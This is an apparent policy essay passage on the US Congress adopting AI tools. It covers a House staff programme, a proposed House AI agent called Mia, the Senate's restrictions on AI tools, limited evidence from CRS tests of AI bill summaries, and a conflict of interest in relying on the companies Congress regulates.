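House leaders promote AI tools as a way for staff to get more work done, and nobody behind these proposals seems to offer them as a replacement for experts. In August 2026 the House began a programme that gives mentors and a secure place to work to staff who build their own tools, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans*. Its backers have also requested money for an AI agent called Mia, which would draw on House systems and data. Wilson (2026), of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, wants a nonpartisan House office to teach members and aides to use AI. That would replace some training that philanthropy now pays for.

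The Senate is further behind. Its offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not allowed to use the more advanced tools that the regulatory debate is about, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Critics quoted in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) say politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. This is an argument for using the tools to learn about AI, which is more modest than using them as advisers.

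There is little evidence on how well AI tools work in Congress. CRS got disappointing results when it tested AI-written bill summaries, but some of the models were old. In one test, an intern's transcription tool accurately counted votes on amendments. Neither result shows whether aides draft better AI bills with a current model than without one, though a simple experiment could test this.

Today's AI models can probably explain a training threshold or compare four versions of a bill faster than any office in these proposals could, which would remove much of the delay. But the companies that make the best models are the ones Congress is trying to regulate, which creates a conflict of interest. Models also can't report information that nobody wrote down. Mia could search only what House offices keep in House systems, and members who leave Congress own their office files.
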